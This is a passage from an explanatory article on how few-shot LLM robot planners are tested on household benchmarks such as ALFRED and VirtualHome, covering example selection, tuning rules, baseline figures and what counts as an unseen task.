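# Testing whether robot planning agents generalise from a few examples to unseen long tasks

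## What a robot planning agent does and how a test of it runs

A robot planning agent is a program that takes an instruction in everyday language, such as "put a washed potato slice on the table", works out the steps and has a robot carry them out. In most research, both the robot and the house are simulated. Since about 2022, the planner has usually been a large language model or a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. These models are already trained on enormous amounts of text, so researchers can give one a handful of example tasks, or none, then test it on tasks that were not among the examples. They report the success rate, which is the share of attempts that completed the task.

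An agent that completes 60% of a benchmark's "unseen" kitchen tasks might do about as well on a chore its testers never thought of, or it might fail nearly every time. To judge which is more likely, we need to know which examples the agent had, how far the test tasks differ from them, what counted as success and how many attempts the figure is based on.

### One instruction from start to finish

The planner is the part of the agent that receives an instruction and turns it into a plan, an ordered list of subgoals. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used set of simulated household chores, gives the example "Put a hot potato slice on the counter". *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) writes each subgoal as an action paired with an object and allows eight actions: go to, pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice. A correct plan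 for the potato instruction would look something like this: go to a knife, pick it up, go to a potato, slice it, put the knife down, pick up a slice, go to the microwave, open it, put the slice in, close it, switch it on, switch it off, open it, take the slice out, close it, go to the counter, put the slice down.

That is seventeen subgoals for a five-minute job, and the order matters. The simulated robot has one arm, so a plan that begins "pick up the potato and slice it" fails, although a person reading it would see nothing wrong. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPlan*, single out this very mistake as one that language models are prone to make. Some mistakes are also permanent. If the task calls for a whole apple and the agent slices the only apple in the kitchen, no later step can repair the damage. Tasks of this sort, with many steps that depend on earlier ones, are what researchers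 call long-horizon. (Plan lengths are hard to compare across papers, because the size of a subgoal varies. ALFRED treats the whole business of heating as one subgoal and so averages only 7.5 per task.)

The controller turns each subgoal into movements. In ALFRED these are primitive simulator actions: moving ahead, turning left or right, tilting the camera up or down, and seven ways of handling an object, for which the agent must also outline the object in the camera image. Once the controller has the plan, it doesn't need the instruction. Song and colleagues express this in probabilities as P(Lₗ | I, Lₕ, E) = P(Lₗ | Lₕ, E), where I is the instruction, E the environment, Lₕ the plan and Lₗ the sequence of primitive actions. A researcher can therefore replace the planner and keep the rest of the robot. Song and colleagues did this with an existing agent called HLSM, replacing its planner with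 a language model.

Some tests do not use a real controller. *LOTA-BENCH* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) maps a step such as "pick up the plate" straight to a simulator command and assumes that the agent already has the location of every object. Such simplifications make a large difference to the score, so a planner's score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test handled perception and control. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) trained a planner in a text-only version of ALFRED, where the agent reads descriptions and types commands. The planner completed 35% of unseen tasks in text, 26% in the three-dimensional simulator with perfect object detection and a controller that teleported between locations, and 10% in the simulator with an actual object detector and path-finder.

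During execution the agent observes a camera image, a list of detected objects, or a line of text on whether the last action worked, but never the full state of the house. If the potato is inside a closed fridge, the plan above fails at its third step. Song and colleagues deal with this by replanning. Whenever an action fails or a subgoal takes too many steps, their agent prompts the language model again, adding the subgoals already completed and the objects detected so far. In their example, the agent has failed to find a potato but has detected a fridge, and the new plan begins with looking in the fridge. On ALFRED's unseen test tasks, with only the overall goal as instruction, replanning raised their success rate from 11.58% to 13.41%, or about 28 more completed episodes out of 1,529.

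An episode is one attempt at one task. It ends when the agent issues a stop command or reaches a limit, which in ALFRED is 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions. The attempt succeeds only if the simulator's final state meets every goal condition. The hot potato slice task has four: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. Without the last condition, an agent could pass by heating one slice and putting another on the counter. Researchers often report a separate score for partial completion.

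### Tasks as triples

Song and colleagues define a task as a triple (I, E, G): the instruction, the environment and the goal test. For testing purposes E has to include the starting state, meaning the room, every object in it and where each one is. G takes the final state and returns pass or fail. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, write it out. If s is the state at the end of the episode and g₁ to g_K are the goal conditions, then

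success = 1 if g₁(s) and g₂(s) and … and g_K(s) all hold, and 0 otherwise.

The formula does not include the agent's own announcement that it has finished. This matters because agents do stop early. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the errors in a sample of GPT-4o's failed household episodes, and 13% were cases in which the model had wrongly treated the task as complete.

Changing any member of the triple gives a different task instance. The same sentence about the potato calls for different plans depending on whether the potato is on the table or in the fridge, so an instruction can appear word for word among the examples while the task is new. A reworded instruction may also describe a task that is already among the examples. "Unseen" may therefore refer to the instruction, the environment, the goal or some mixture, and its meaning varies between benchmarks.

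The goal test checks only the listed conditions, so an agent that leaves every cupboard open on its way to the counter still passes. The test also works only if someone can write G down. Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark for language models that make decisions for simulated robots, includes the task "pet the cat", which leaves no trace in the final state. Its developers had to record the touch itself as a goal, and 162 of their 801 goals for one simulator are actions of this type. A request such as "make the kitchen look nicer" has no obvious G, and tests with automatic scoring tend to leave such requests out.

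### Two ways to learn from a demonstration

A demonstration is an example task together with a correct plan or a recording of a correct execution. There are two standard ways to use one.

Pasting a demonstration into the model's prompt as an in-context example takes less computation than training on it. A prompt from Choi and colleagues pairs the request "Put a spoon in the sink" with the steps find a spoon, pick up the spoon, find a sink, put down the spoon, done. Several such pairs come before the new instruction, and the model continues the pattern. The model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) don't change, so the examples have no effect once they are out of the prompt. The prompt often contains fewer examples than the method draws on. Song and colleagues took 100 demonstrations from ALFRED's 21,023 training pairs and put nine of those 100 in the prompt for each test task.

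Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues the model's training on the demonstrations and changes its weights, so the effect lasts. *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs* (2023) is a case study that fine-tunes GPT-2, a small early language model, as a robot planner using ALFRED. *MemCompiler* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It retrieves notes from earlier episodes and uses a second, fine-tuned model to select which of them to give the main model at each step.

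Of these early results, Song and colleagues' give the fairest comparison of training with prompting, because they kept the rest of the robot the same. With 100 demonstrations and step-by-step instructions, HLSM's own planner, retrained on those 100, completed 0.61% of ALFRED's unseen test tasks. GPT-3, prompted with examples drawn from the same 100, completed 16.42%. When given only the overall goal, GPT-3 completed 13.41%, and HLSM completed 20.27% after training on all 21,023 pairs. GPT-3 therefore completed about two-thirds as many tasks as the fully trained planner, using less than half a percent of the data. Most of the knowledge it used, such as that food is often in fridges and that microwaves heat things, must have come from its earlier training, which is a large part of why few-shot results are hard to interpret.

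Later figures are all higher. Lin and colleagues report that the best ALFRED method trained on thousands of pairs completes 62% of unseen test tasks, the best method with an example set completes 42%, and their own method, which uses no labelled demonstrations, completes 36%. The agents also differ in how they detect objects and search rooms, so the gaps cannot be attributed to how they learn.

### The test beds

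Many studies use the same few test beds. Huang and colleagues still drew on ALFRED, ALFWorld and VirtualHome in October 2026 to test the newest models.

ALFRED runs in the AI2-THOR simulator and covers 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. It has 8,055 demonstrations, which average 50 primitive actions, and 25,743 instructions that crowd workers wrote for them. There are seven task types, and *AgentSpec* (2026) gives an example of each: place a bat on the bed, put two pillows on the sofa, put a heated apple in the fridge, cool bread and place it on the countertop, clean a mug and place it on the coffee machine, examine a pencil under a desk lamp, and place a box containing keys on a chair. That paper's ALFRED test consists of only those seven tasks. The unseen test set has 1,529 episodes in eight rooms that do not occur in training. Each demonstration has at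 least three instructions, so the 1,529 episodes cover only about 500 different set-ups. People using a keyboard and mouse completed 91 of 100 sampled tasks. ALFRED omits the physical difficulty of handling things. The robot moves on a grid, and if it outlines the right mug within reach, the simulator puts the mug in its hand.

ALFWorld is the text version. It keeps six of the seven types, with 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unseen ones. An episode opens with a description, and the agent answers with commands such as "take", "open" or "heat". *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reproduces a description that starts "You are in the middle of a room" and lists the furniture. Heating takes a single command, whereas the plan above needed eight subgoals. ALFWorld leaves out slicing and portable containers, so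 the potato slice could not appear in it. The simulator can also run the same tasks with images, though the agent then gets a ready-made map of the furniture.

For *VirtualHome* (2018), crowd workers described everyday activities and wrote them out as short programs that control a character in a simulated home. In *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) count 2,821 human-written programs averaging 11.6 steps and 5,193 synthetic ones averaging 9.6, in eight homes. The original programs lack goal conditions, as Choi and colleagues point out, so people had to judge the results. Later studies have added goals and chosen their own test sets. Embodied Agent Interface uses 338 instructions, Choi and colleagues use 100 tasks from a related dataset, and Huang and colleagues use 21 programs. Two success rates reported on VirtualHome may therefore share only the simulator.

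Habitat is a simulator for home-assistant robots. *Habitat 2.0* (2021) came with furnished apartments and three chores (tidying the house, preparing groceries and setting the table) that mostly test movement and handling. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) added a planning benchmark called Language Rearrangement, with 150,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks. The paper's agent completed 42% of the test tasks, but it learned by trial and error in the simulator rather than from a few examples. The version now used to test planners has 70 skills, all of them forms of going somewhere, picking up, placing, opening or closing, so nothing can be washed, heated or cut. But the robot can go only to furniture, not directly to an object, so it has to search.

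EmbodiedBench has 1,128 test tasks in four environments. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat test planning, with 300 tasks each in six subsets of 50. One subset in each is for long-horizon tasks, which in EB-ALFRED typically take more than 15 steps. The other two environments test navigation (300 tasks) and control of a robot arm (228). The planner gets ten in-context examples by default and can take at most 30 steps on a household task. The EB-ALFRED tasks come from a part of ALFRED whose rooms also occur in ALFRED's training set, so the benchmark was not designed to test planners in unfamiliar rooms. Its household tasks also don't test vision much, since GPT-4o completed 56.3% of EB-ALFRED with camera images and 58.0% without them.

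## Choosing the examples the agent is given

A few-shot regime sets how many demonstrations a method may use, what kinds, and how they get into the prompt. Papers usually describe it in a paragraph or two, yet changing one part of it can halve a planner's accuracy. LLM-Planner, built by Song and colleagues, is a useful example because later systems copied much of its regime.

### One hundred demonstrations, nine at a time

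Song and colleagues drew their example pool of 100 demonstrations at random from ALFRED's 21,023 training pairs. They stratified the sample by ALFRED's seven task types so that every type would be represented. They set the pool size as a target and did not base it on an experiment.

For each test task, a program searches a pool of 100 demonstrations and puts the nine whose instructions are most like the new one into the prompt. To compare instructions, it uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to turn each one into a list of numbers called an embedding, then measures the distance between embeddings. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. This method is called k-nearest-neighbour retrieval, here with k = 9. If the task is to cook a potato, an example about cooking an egg should help more than one about cleaning a plate.

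To find out how much this matters, Song and colleagues replaced the nine nearest examples with nine random ones from the same pool. Plan accuracy, the share of generated plans that exactly match the reference plan, fell from 40.59% to 17.48%. Another feature, a small bonus for the names of objects present in the room, added only 2.5 percentage points.

Some arithmetic suggests why the drop is so large. Suppose the pool holds about 14 demonstrations of each type. Nine random picks will then contain, on average, just over one of the right type, and about a quarter of the time they will contain none. Retrieval can fill the whole prompt with close relatives of the test task. (Whether the planner then simply copies them is a separate question, which needs its own controls.)

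The size of the pool also matters, mostly when the pool is small. On validation tasks in unseen rooms, LLM-Planner completed 10.06% with a pool of 50, 15.36% with 100, 16.59% with 500 and 17.80% with the full training set of 21,023. HLSM, the agent whose planner Song and colleagues replaced, improved mostly with larger training sets. With its original planner, it completed no tasks with 100 demonstrations, 1.59% with 1,000, 9.51% with 10,000 and 18.28% with the full set, slightly more than LLM-Planner.

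Song and colleagues retrained HLSM's planner with the settings its developers had chosen for the full dataset, but tuned LLM-Planner for 100 examples. HLSM's score of zero shows that this trained planner fails with so little data. A trained planner designed for 100 demonstrations might do better, though probably not well.

### Tuning on the same hundred

Researchers also have to choose the prompt's wording, the number of examples in it and even its punctuation. They usually try several versions on a large set of held-out tasks with known answers and keep the best. But those answers are also labelled data, and a method that uses a thousand of them is not learning from a few examples in the ordinary sense.

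In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish true few-shot learning, where researchers choose settings using only the few examples, from tuned few-shot learning, where they also use a held-out set. Perez and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a tuned method with an ordinary trained model that gets the same total amount of data, counting both the examples and the held-out set.

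Song and colleagues follow the true few-shot rule by leave-one-out validation. They take one demonstration out of the pool, let the planner write a plan for its instruction using examples from the other 99, and check the plan against the correct one. They repeat this for every demonstration. For a candidate setting A, the score is

score(A) = (1/100) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀),

where cᵢ is 1 if the plan for instruction i matches the demonstration's plan and 0 if not. They then keep the setting with the highest score. In this way they compared, for instance, "PickupObject" with "Pick up" as the name of an action, and commas with full stops as separators. They also looked at how accuracy changes with larger pools, but only after the main experiments, so that the answer could not affect the design.

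The rule keeps the count of examples accurate, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. Perez and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of factual questions, with five examples and up to 16 candidate prompts per question type. Prompts chosen by cross-validation were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best candidate. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average candidate. LLM-Planner's settings were chosen using 100 plans rather than five facts, so they probably depend less on chance, but a true few-shot score may still understate what the model could do with a better prompt.

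LLM-Planner would still have beaten HLSM under a looser rule on tuning data. ALFRED's validation sets contain 1,641 tasks. If Song and colleagues had tuned on all of them, the fair comparison would be with a planner trained on 1,741 demonstrations, and HLSM completed under 2% of tasks with 1,000 demonstrations and under 10% with 10,000. When the gap between planners is smaller, the tuning data could change the result.

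Leave-one-out validation is also limited in what it can tune for. When one demonstration is held out, a dozen or so of the same type remain in the pool, so the procedure favours settings that work well on familiar kinds of task.

### Retrieval by text and image

An instruction such as "Cut the apple" doesn't describe the room, so an example in which a knife lies on the counter may mislead the agent if no knife is in sight. In *Multi-Modal Grounded Planning and Efficient Replanning For Learning Embodied Agents*, Kim, Kim and Choi therefore retrieve examples by both the wording of the instruction and what the agent sees on receiving it. Their system, FLARE, otherwise follows LLM-Planner's setup, with 100 demonstrations covering all seven task types and nine in each prompt.

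FLARE compares the new instruction with each stored instruction using BERT, and the agent's surrounding views with each stored set of views using CLIP, a model that produces embeddings of images. Each comparison gives a cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Writing s_l,i for the language similarity of demonstration i and s_e,i for its environment similarity, the combined score is

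s_m,i = w_l × s_l,i / (s_l,1 + … + s_l,N) + w_e × s_e,i / (s_e,1 + … + s_e,N),

where N is the size of the pool and w_l and w_e are weights. The nine demonstrations with the highest scores go into the prompt.

Kim and colleagues set the two weights equal to treat words and images alike, but the formula doesn't quite do that. Dividing by the sums gives both lists the same average, 1/N, but not the same spread. If the rooms in the pool all look about equally similar while the instructions vary a lot, the instructions will decide the ranking almost alone. A tester who uses this kind of rule should check how often the images change which examples the planner gets.

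FLARE also replans differently, without calling the language model again. When the agent can't find an object, a program replaces the object's name in the plan with that of the most similar object seen so far. If the plan names a "StatueStep" and the house has only a shelf, the agent goes to the shelf.

### How much of the gain comes from the language model

Given the goal and step-by-step instructions, FLARE completed 40.88% of ALFRED's unseen test tasks, compared with 16.42% for LLM-Planner. Better retrieval and replanning seem to have more than doubled the success rate.

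But LLM-Planner ran on GPT-3 and FLARE on GPT-4. When Kim and colleagues ran FLARE with LLaMA2, a smaller open model, it completed 17.79% of tasks, 23 points fewer than with GPT-4. That drop is nearly as large as the 24-point gap between FLARE with GPT-4 and LLM-Planner.

Their ablations make it possible to split that gap. With GPT-3.5, text-only retrieval and no replanning, so without either of the parts that the paper proposes, FLARE still completed 28.58%. Adding both parts raised this to 31.79%, and moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised it to 40.88%. Of the 24.46 points, then, about 3 come from the proposed parts, 9 from the step up to GPT-4, and 12 from everything else that differs between the two agents. (The split would shift somewhat if the changes came in another order.)

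"Everything else" includes the move from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, a different way of finding paths, and a different vocabulary for plans. LLM-Planner has to spell out cleaning as a series of steps with a sink and a tap. FLARE has a single "clean" action, and it also combines walking to an object and picking it up into one step. Shorter plans have fewer steps that can go wrong. *Hindsight Planner* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a 12-step task, where a planner that gets each step right 90% of the time produces a fully correct plan only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). With five steps, the same planner would succeed 59% of the time.

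The language model doesn't fully explain the difference either. Kim and colleagues reran LLM-Planner's method, without replanning, on the models they had used for FLARE. With GPT-3.5, its plan accuracy in unseen rooms was 31.67%, against 55.66% for FLARE. With GPT-4, it was 30.12% against 67.48%. Switching to GPT-4 raised FLARE's accuracy by 12 points but didn't improve LLM-Planner's, so a method's score on a new model can't be predicted by adding a fixed bonus. The only safe way to compare the methods is to run both on each model. Kim and colleagues did this for plan accuracy, which the difference in vocabulary affects, but not for completed tasks.

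Hindsight Planner has a similar problem. It searches a few steps ahead, using several calls to the language model to propose and judge actions. Yang and colleagues compare it with LLM-Planner, using HLSM's controller for both, which makes the comparison better than most. Given only the goal, Hindsight Planner scores 18.77% on the unseen test tasks and LLM-Planner scores 13.41%. But Hindsight Planner used GPT-4 Turbo, and its pool had 140 demonstrations, 20 for each task type. It also ran on those 140 tasks beforehand, and the language model rewrote its imperfect attempts into further examples. The 5-point gain could come from any of these differences.

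### What "zero-shot" and "few-shot" leave out

Zhai, Sha and Li (2026) describe *AtomTree* as fully zero-shot, meaning that they took no labelled demonstrations from ALFRED. It is not zero-shot in the literal sense, because its prompt contains a small number of worked examples, which they included to fix the format of the answers. AtomTree builds its plan as a tree, deciding at each point whether to break a subgoal down further or act on it. The planner also has ready-made actions for heating, cleaning and cooling. It completed 41.20% of the unseen test tasks when given only the goal of each task.

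FlowPlan, a method by Lin and colleagues that needs no labelled demonstrations, likewise has a sample answer in its prompt. It also relies on rules that people wrote with the benchmark in mind. The language model first sorts each instruction into one of ALFRED's seven task types, then receives a description of that type and its constraints, such as having to hold the knife while slicing. Later, a program checks the plan against rules about which sequences of actions are valid, and the language model repairs names that the simulator doesn't recognise. Without this checking stage, success on validation tasks in unseen rooms fell from 42.87% to 20.10%. Writing a few rules takes much less work than labelling thousands of demonstrations, but the test tasks belong to the same types that the rules describe.

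Researchers disagree about which planners are zero-shot and which are few-shot. *Socratic Planner* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that questions itself about the task before writing a plan, and calls it zero-shot, but Yang and colleagues list it as few-shot. Its reported score on the unseen test tasks also varies, from 9.94% in Lin and colleagues' table to 10.66% in Yang and colleagues' and 13.47% in Zhai and colleagues'. Different versions of the paper or different inputs may explain the variation, which a reader of only one table would not see.

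In LLM-Planner and Hindsight Planner, "few-shot" describes only the planner. Both systems borrow HLSM's object detection, depth estimation and navigation. In *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution*, Blukis, Paxton and colleagues (2021) trained those parts on the recorded executions in ALFRED's full training set, with the true depth and object labels for each image. Song and colleagues point out that this training used only simulator data, with no instructions or human annotation. That is a fair defence if the purpose is to save on written instructions, but the "100 examples" still leave out the data from which the rest of the robot learned what ALFRED's objects and rooms look like.

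Perception models strongly affect the score. When Blukis and colleagues gave HLSM perfect object labels and depth, without changing the planner or its examples, its success on validation tasks in unseen rooms rose from 18.3% to 40.2%. Anyone moving a few-shot planner to a new simulator or a real house would have to find or train new perception models for it, and the few-shot count doesn't include that work.

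### Matching the input and checking the baseline

ALFRED's instructions consist of a goal, such as putting a washed potato slice on the table, and an optional list of steps. The people who wrote the steps were watching a recording of the task, so the list is close to the plan in everyday words. A planner that receives the list has to translate it and fill gaps. If it gets only the goal, it has to work out the steps itself, which is what most people would want from a household robot and what a test of long tasks should measure.

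The two settings give quite different success rates on the 1,529 unseen test tasks, as the table below shows. The table also includes RePlan-Bot (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adds a language model to an agent whose planner learned from the full training set.

| System | Language model | Goal only | Goal plus steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLSM's planner, refitted on 100 examples | none of the large models | – | 0.61% |
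| LLM-Planner | GPT-3 | 13.41% | 16.42% |
| Hindsight Planner | GPT-4 Turbo | 18.77% | – |
| FLARE | LLaMA2 | 13.73% | 17.79% |
| FLARE | GPT-3.5 | 25.38% | 31.79% |
| FLARE | GPT-4 | 32.57% | 40.88% |
| FlowPlan | GPT-4 | – | 35.64% |
| AtomTree | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.20% | – |
| RePlan-Bot | added to a trained planner | 44.79% | 47.61% |

AtomTree leads FLARE by 8.6 points when both are given only the goal, although each system's best figure is about 41%. Zhai and colleagues correctly compare only goal-only scores and leave out FlowPlan because it needs step-by-step instructions. The systems still use different language models, though, so the lead can't be credited to the tree alone. Their ablation is better evidence for the method because it used DeepSeek-V3 throughout. The full system completed 42.39% of validation tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 14.01% for a version that chose one action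 at a time, without the tree, the memory or the replanning.

Even a careful comparison can go wrong if the baseline figure is wrong, and papers disagree on the figures for HLSM. Blukis and colleagues report that HLSM, using only the goal in training and testing, completed 20.27% of the unseen test tasks and met 30.31% of the goal conditions. Song and colleagues also list HLSM under goal only with 20.27% of tasks, but with 27.24% of goal conditions. Kim and colleagues list the original pair of figures under goal plus steps and give 16.29% and 27.24% for goal only, as do Gong and colleagues. Song and colleagues' row therefore seems to combine two sets of results.

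The best source for HLSM's goal-only score is its developers' own paper, so 20.27% is the figure to use. The alternative, 16.29%, would make LLM-Planner's 13.41% more than four-fifths of HLSM's score instead of about two-thirds, and would put Hindsight Planner, at 18.77%, ahead of the fully trained HLSM instead of behind it.

Yang and colleagues copied the mixed row, which affected their main claim. They write that a few-shot agent had, for the first time, nearly matched and in three places surpassed a fully supervised one. For success on test tasks in familiar rooms, they report 25.51% against 25.11% for HLSM, but Blukis and colleagues give HLSM's figure as 29.94%. For goal conditions on unseen test tasks, they report 28.29% against 27.24%, but HLSM's original figure is 30.31%. Their agent is still ahead only on validation tasks in unseen rooms, with 19.00% against 18.28%. That is a difference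 of about six tasks out of 821, and HLSM's own score on that set had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five runs. It is fair to say that their agent nearly matched HLSM, but not that it surpassed it.

This check only required reading the baseline's original paper alongside the tables that cite it, with no new experiments. It is one of the easiest checks and worth doing before more elaborate ones.

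### What a tester has to fix and report

Most of these ambiguities would disappear if papers stated six things, ideally before the first test run.

1. The size of the pool, counting every labelled demonstration that the method draws on, together with any attempts that the agent made on training tasks. Results at several sizes are better than one, and so are results from several random draws, since one lucky set of 100 can flatter a method.
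2. The number of examples in each prompt, for each part of the system that has one. Hindsight Planner's two planning actors get two each, while the module that guesses the details of the task gets five.
3. The coverage of task types: how many demonstrations of each type the pool holds, and whether every type in the test also appears there.
4. The selection rule, including what it compares and which model computes the similarity. A run with random examples from the same pool shows how much the rule contributes.
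5. The data used for tuning. Yang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues all give ablations on ALFRED's validation tasks, and Kim and colleagues give theirs on the test tasks. That is a reasonable way to explain a finished system. If the same scores also guided its design, the system is a tuned few-shot one, and readers need to know.
6. The other trained parts and the human help: the detector and controller with their training data, ready-made actions, hand-written rules, the language model's exact version, and whether the agent received the steps.

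LLM-Planner's good score under such a regime means a large saving in annotation. With 100 demonstrations, it did about as well on validation tasks in unseen rooms as HLSM would with between 10,000 and 21,023. This is useful for anyone who has to pay people to write instructions.

Song and colleagues found that plan accuracy in unseen rooms ranged from 36% to 51% across the seven task types and didn't closely follow their difficulty. They take this as a sign that a few examples in the prompt may be enough for the planner to handle varied kinds of task. But their sampling ensured that the pool contained examples of all seven types, so the result applies only to known types. To learn how the planner handles a type it has no example of, a tester would have to remove one type from the pool and test on it.

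## Building a test set of unseen tasks

Removing one task type from the pool makes that type new to the planner, but the rooms, objects and phrasing may still be familiar. Researchers use "unseen" and "out-of-distribution" for changes of very different sizes, from moving an apple to another shelf to switching simulators. These terms are not very informative unless the tester states what the tasks differ from and in what way.

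### Different from what

An agent relies on several sets of data: the examples in its prompt, the pool they come from, the recordings used to train its detector and controller, and the text and images used to train its language model. A task can be new relative to one of these and familiar relative to another. ALFRED's unseen rooms are new to HLSM's perception models, but if a language model receives only a list of object names, a new room changes its input only slightly.

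*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned motor policy, the kind of model that would serve as a controller, on eight tasks that were absent from its training. However, the policy could consult ten demonstrations of each task while performing it, so in a test of a few-shot planner those tasks would count as seen. The method raised success on them from 6.2% to 23.8%, which shows how well the policy can follow new demonstrations but not how it would perform without any.

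For a few-shot planner, the sensible reference is the example pool plus any tasks that the developers used for tuning, because the tester can inspect and control both. (Whether the language model met similar tasks in pretraining is a separate question with its own controls.)

### Eight ways for a task to be new

Suppose the pool contains a demonstration of "put the apple in the fridge", recorded in one kitchen with the apple on the counter. A test task can differ from that demonstration in at least eight ways, which can be described in terms of the triple (I, E, G), where I is the instruction, E is the environment with its starting state, and G is the goal test.

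- New room: E changes. The request is the same, but no demonstration comes from this kitchen.
- New object: all three change. The request is for a peach, and no demonstration includes one.
- Odd placement: only the starting state in E changes. The apple is in the dishwasher.
- New wording: only I changes. "The apple needs to stay cold."
- New combination of known goals: I and G change. The request is to put a plate in the fridge. Plates and fridges both occur in the demonstrations, but never in the same goal.
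- New action: G requires something that no demonstration includes, such as filling a cup with water.
- Greater length: G has more conditions, or conditions that take more steps. The apple has to be washed, sliced and chilled, and the plate has to go on the table.
- New domain: everything changes at once, as when an agent with household examples has to sort documents or work in another simulator.

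These changes test different parts of the agent. A new room mostly tests the detector and the path-finder, while a new combination or a longer task mostly tests the planner. The changes also tend to occur together, since a longer task is nearly always a new combination too. Each kind of change also varies in degree. For example, a peach is more similar to an apple than a corkscrew is. The Language Rearrangement benchmark by Szot and colleagues covers two of these kinds of change in one test set, where some tasks reword familiar requests and others require new behaviour, so a single success rate averages two different abilities.

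### What published tests hold constant

ALFRED's unseen sets change the rooms but keep the seven task types, so a good score on them shows that an agent can do familiar types of task in unfamiliar rooms. Recent agents do about as well in unseen rooms as in familiar ones. *GraphThink* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own agent completed 67.71% of test tasks in familiar rooms and 68.52% in unseen ones, and that FLARE completed 40.05% and 40.88%. The older HLSM fell from 29.94% to 20.27%. When only the plans were scored, those of the *GraphThink* agent were correct for 96.22% of validation tasks in familiar rooms and 96.56% in unseen ones.

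The same team built harder tests, including 1,396 long-task samples in 17 new task types, with plans of 7 to 12 subgoals. One instruction is to put a cleaned tomato slice in a bowl on the top shelf and a pan containing a heated potato on the dining table. After ordinary fine-tuning on ALFRED, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did well on ALFRED's validation tasks but planned only 20.57% of the long tasks correctly. Li, Cheng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the close similarity between ALFRED's training and validation sets.

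Their own planner, which starts from the same small model, reached 90.04%. They trained it with rewards for following a task graph, a chart of which subgoal can come after which, and also put the graph in its prompt. That score should be treated with caution because the scoring procedure fails any plan that breaks the graph, so the other planners may have lost marks for plans that would have worked in the simulator.

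The long set also changes both task length and task type, so the fine-tuned model's collapse can't be attributed to either one alone. At seven subgoals, the shortest length in the set, the fine-tuned model had already fallen to 40.63%, which suggests that the new task types hurt it before length did. From nine subgoals on, it was near zero. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that received retrieved examples, fell from 82.59% at seven subgoals to 22.40% at twelve.

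To test new actions, Li, Cheng and colleagues took nine that the simulator supports but ALFRED doesn't use, including breaking, filling and throwing, and made ten task types from them with 400 samples. Their planner got 80.50% right, GPT-5.2 with retrieved examples 65.75%, and the fine-tuned model 16.25%. A planner needs some information about a new action before it can use it, so every test of this kind has to provide some. The researchers added the new actions to the task graph, along with the steps that could come before and after each. The test would be harder if the planner received only the actions' names, so testers should report what information they provided.

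To test the ALFRED-trained planner in a new domain, they moved it to VirtualHome, using a translation layer to map its subgoals to VirtualHome's actions. It planned 90.00% of 100 rearrangement tasks correctly and 76.67% of 90 cooking, cleaning and laundry tasks. After training on VirtualHome itself, the figures were 93.00% and 88.89%, so the planner transferred almost fully to rearrangement but less well to the other chores.

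Two other papers use nearly opposite labels for similar changes. Choi, Kim and Woo (2025), in *NeSyPr*, trained a planner on 77 problems in VirtualHome and 549 in ALFWorld, then tested it on a "seen" and an "unseen" set in each. The seen sets keep the training goals but put the objects in different places. Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, made the same kind of change and called the result "novel scenes". Their change is more extreme because they placed objects at random, so an apple could start in the dishwasher, but neither the seen sets nor the novel scenes contain a new room.

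Choi, Kim and Woo use "unseen" only for entirely new tasks, 52 in VirtualHome and 1,369 in ALFWorld. ALFWorld's own unseen set changes only the rooms. Two papers can therefore both report results on "ALFWorld unseen" without testing the same kind of novelty.

*UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% success on 100 tasks from four domains that it describes as unseen during training: stacking blocks, tidying a desk, kitchen work, and a mixture. The system processes 12,393 robot videos, most showing a single operation such as taking something out of a drawer. Language and vision-language models write a small set of formal rules from each video, stating what must be true before an action and what is true after it. For the test, the system merged 40 of these rule sets, and a conventional planning program used the result to plan each task.

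The test tasks therefore combined known operations in new ways. The 40 rule sets were also selected for this kind of task, so the system benefited from advance information about roughly what the test would contain. One of the four domains closely resembles BlocksWorld, a textbook planning problem that language models have already learned, as Ye and colleagues note.

They also ran a control that more papers should use, in which the planner could use only the single closest rule set for each task. Success fell from 85% to 19%, so most of the tasks required combining what several demonstrations had taught. A tester can run the same kind of check on any few-shot planner by letting it use only the nearest example.

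The table sorts these tests by what changes and what stays familiar.

| Test set | What is new | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| ALFRED, unseen rooms | rooms | the seven task types |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues, long tasks | task types and length | actions |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues, new actions | actions and task types | simulator |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues, VirtualHome | simulator and some actions | the meaning of most subgoals |
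| Choi, Kim and Woo, "seen" | where objects are | goals |
| Choi, Kim and Woo, "unseen" | tasks | simulator |
| Ye and colleagues | combinations of operations | single operations |
| Li, Puig and colleagues, "novel scenes" | where objects are, including odd places | goals |
| Li, Puig and colleagues, "novel tasks" | pairings of object and receptacle | each object and each receptacle |

### New pairs in VirtualHome

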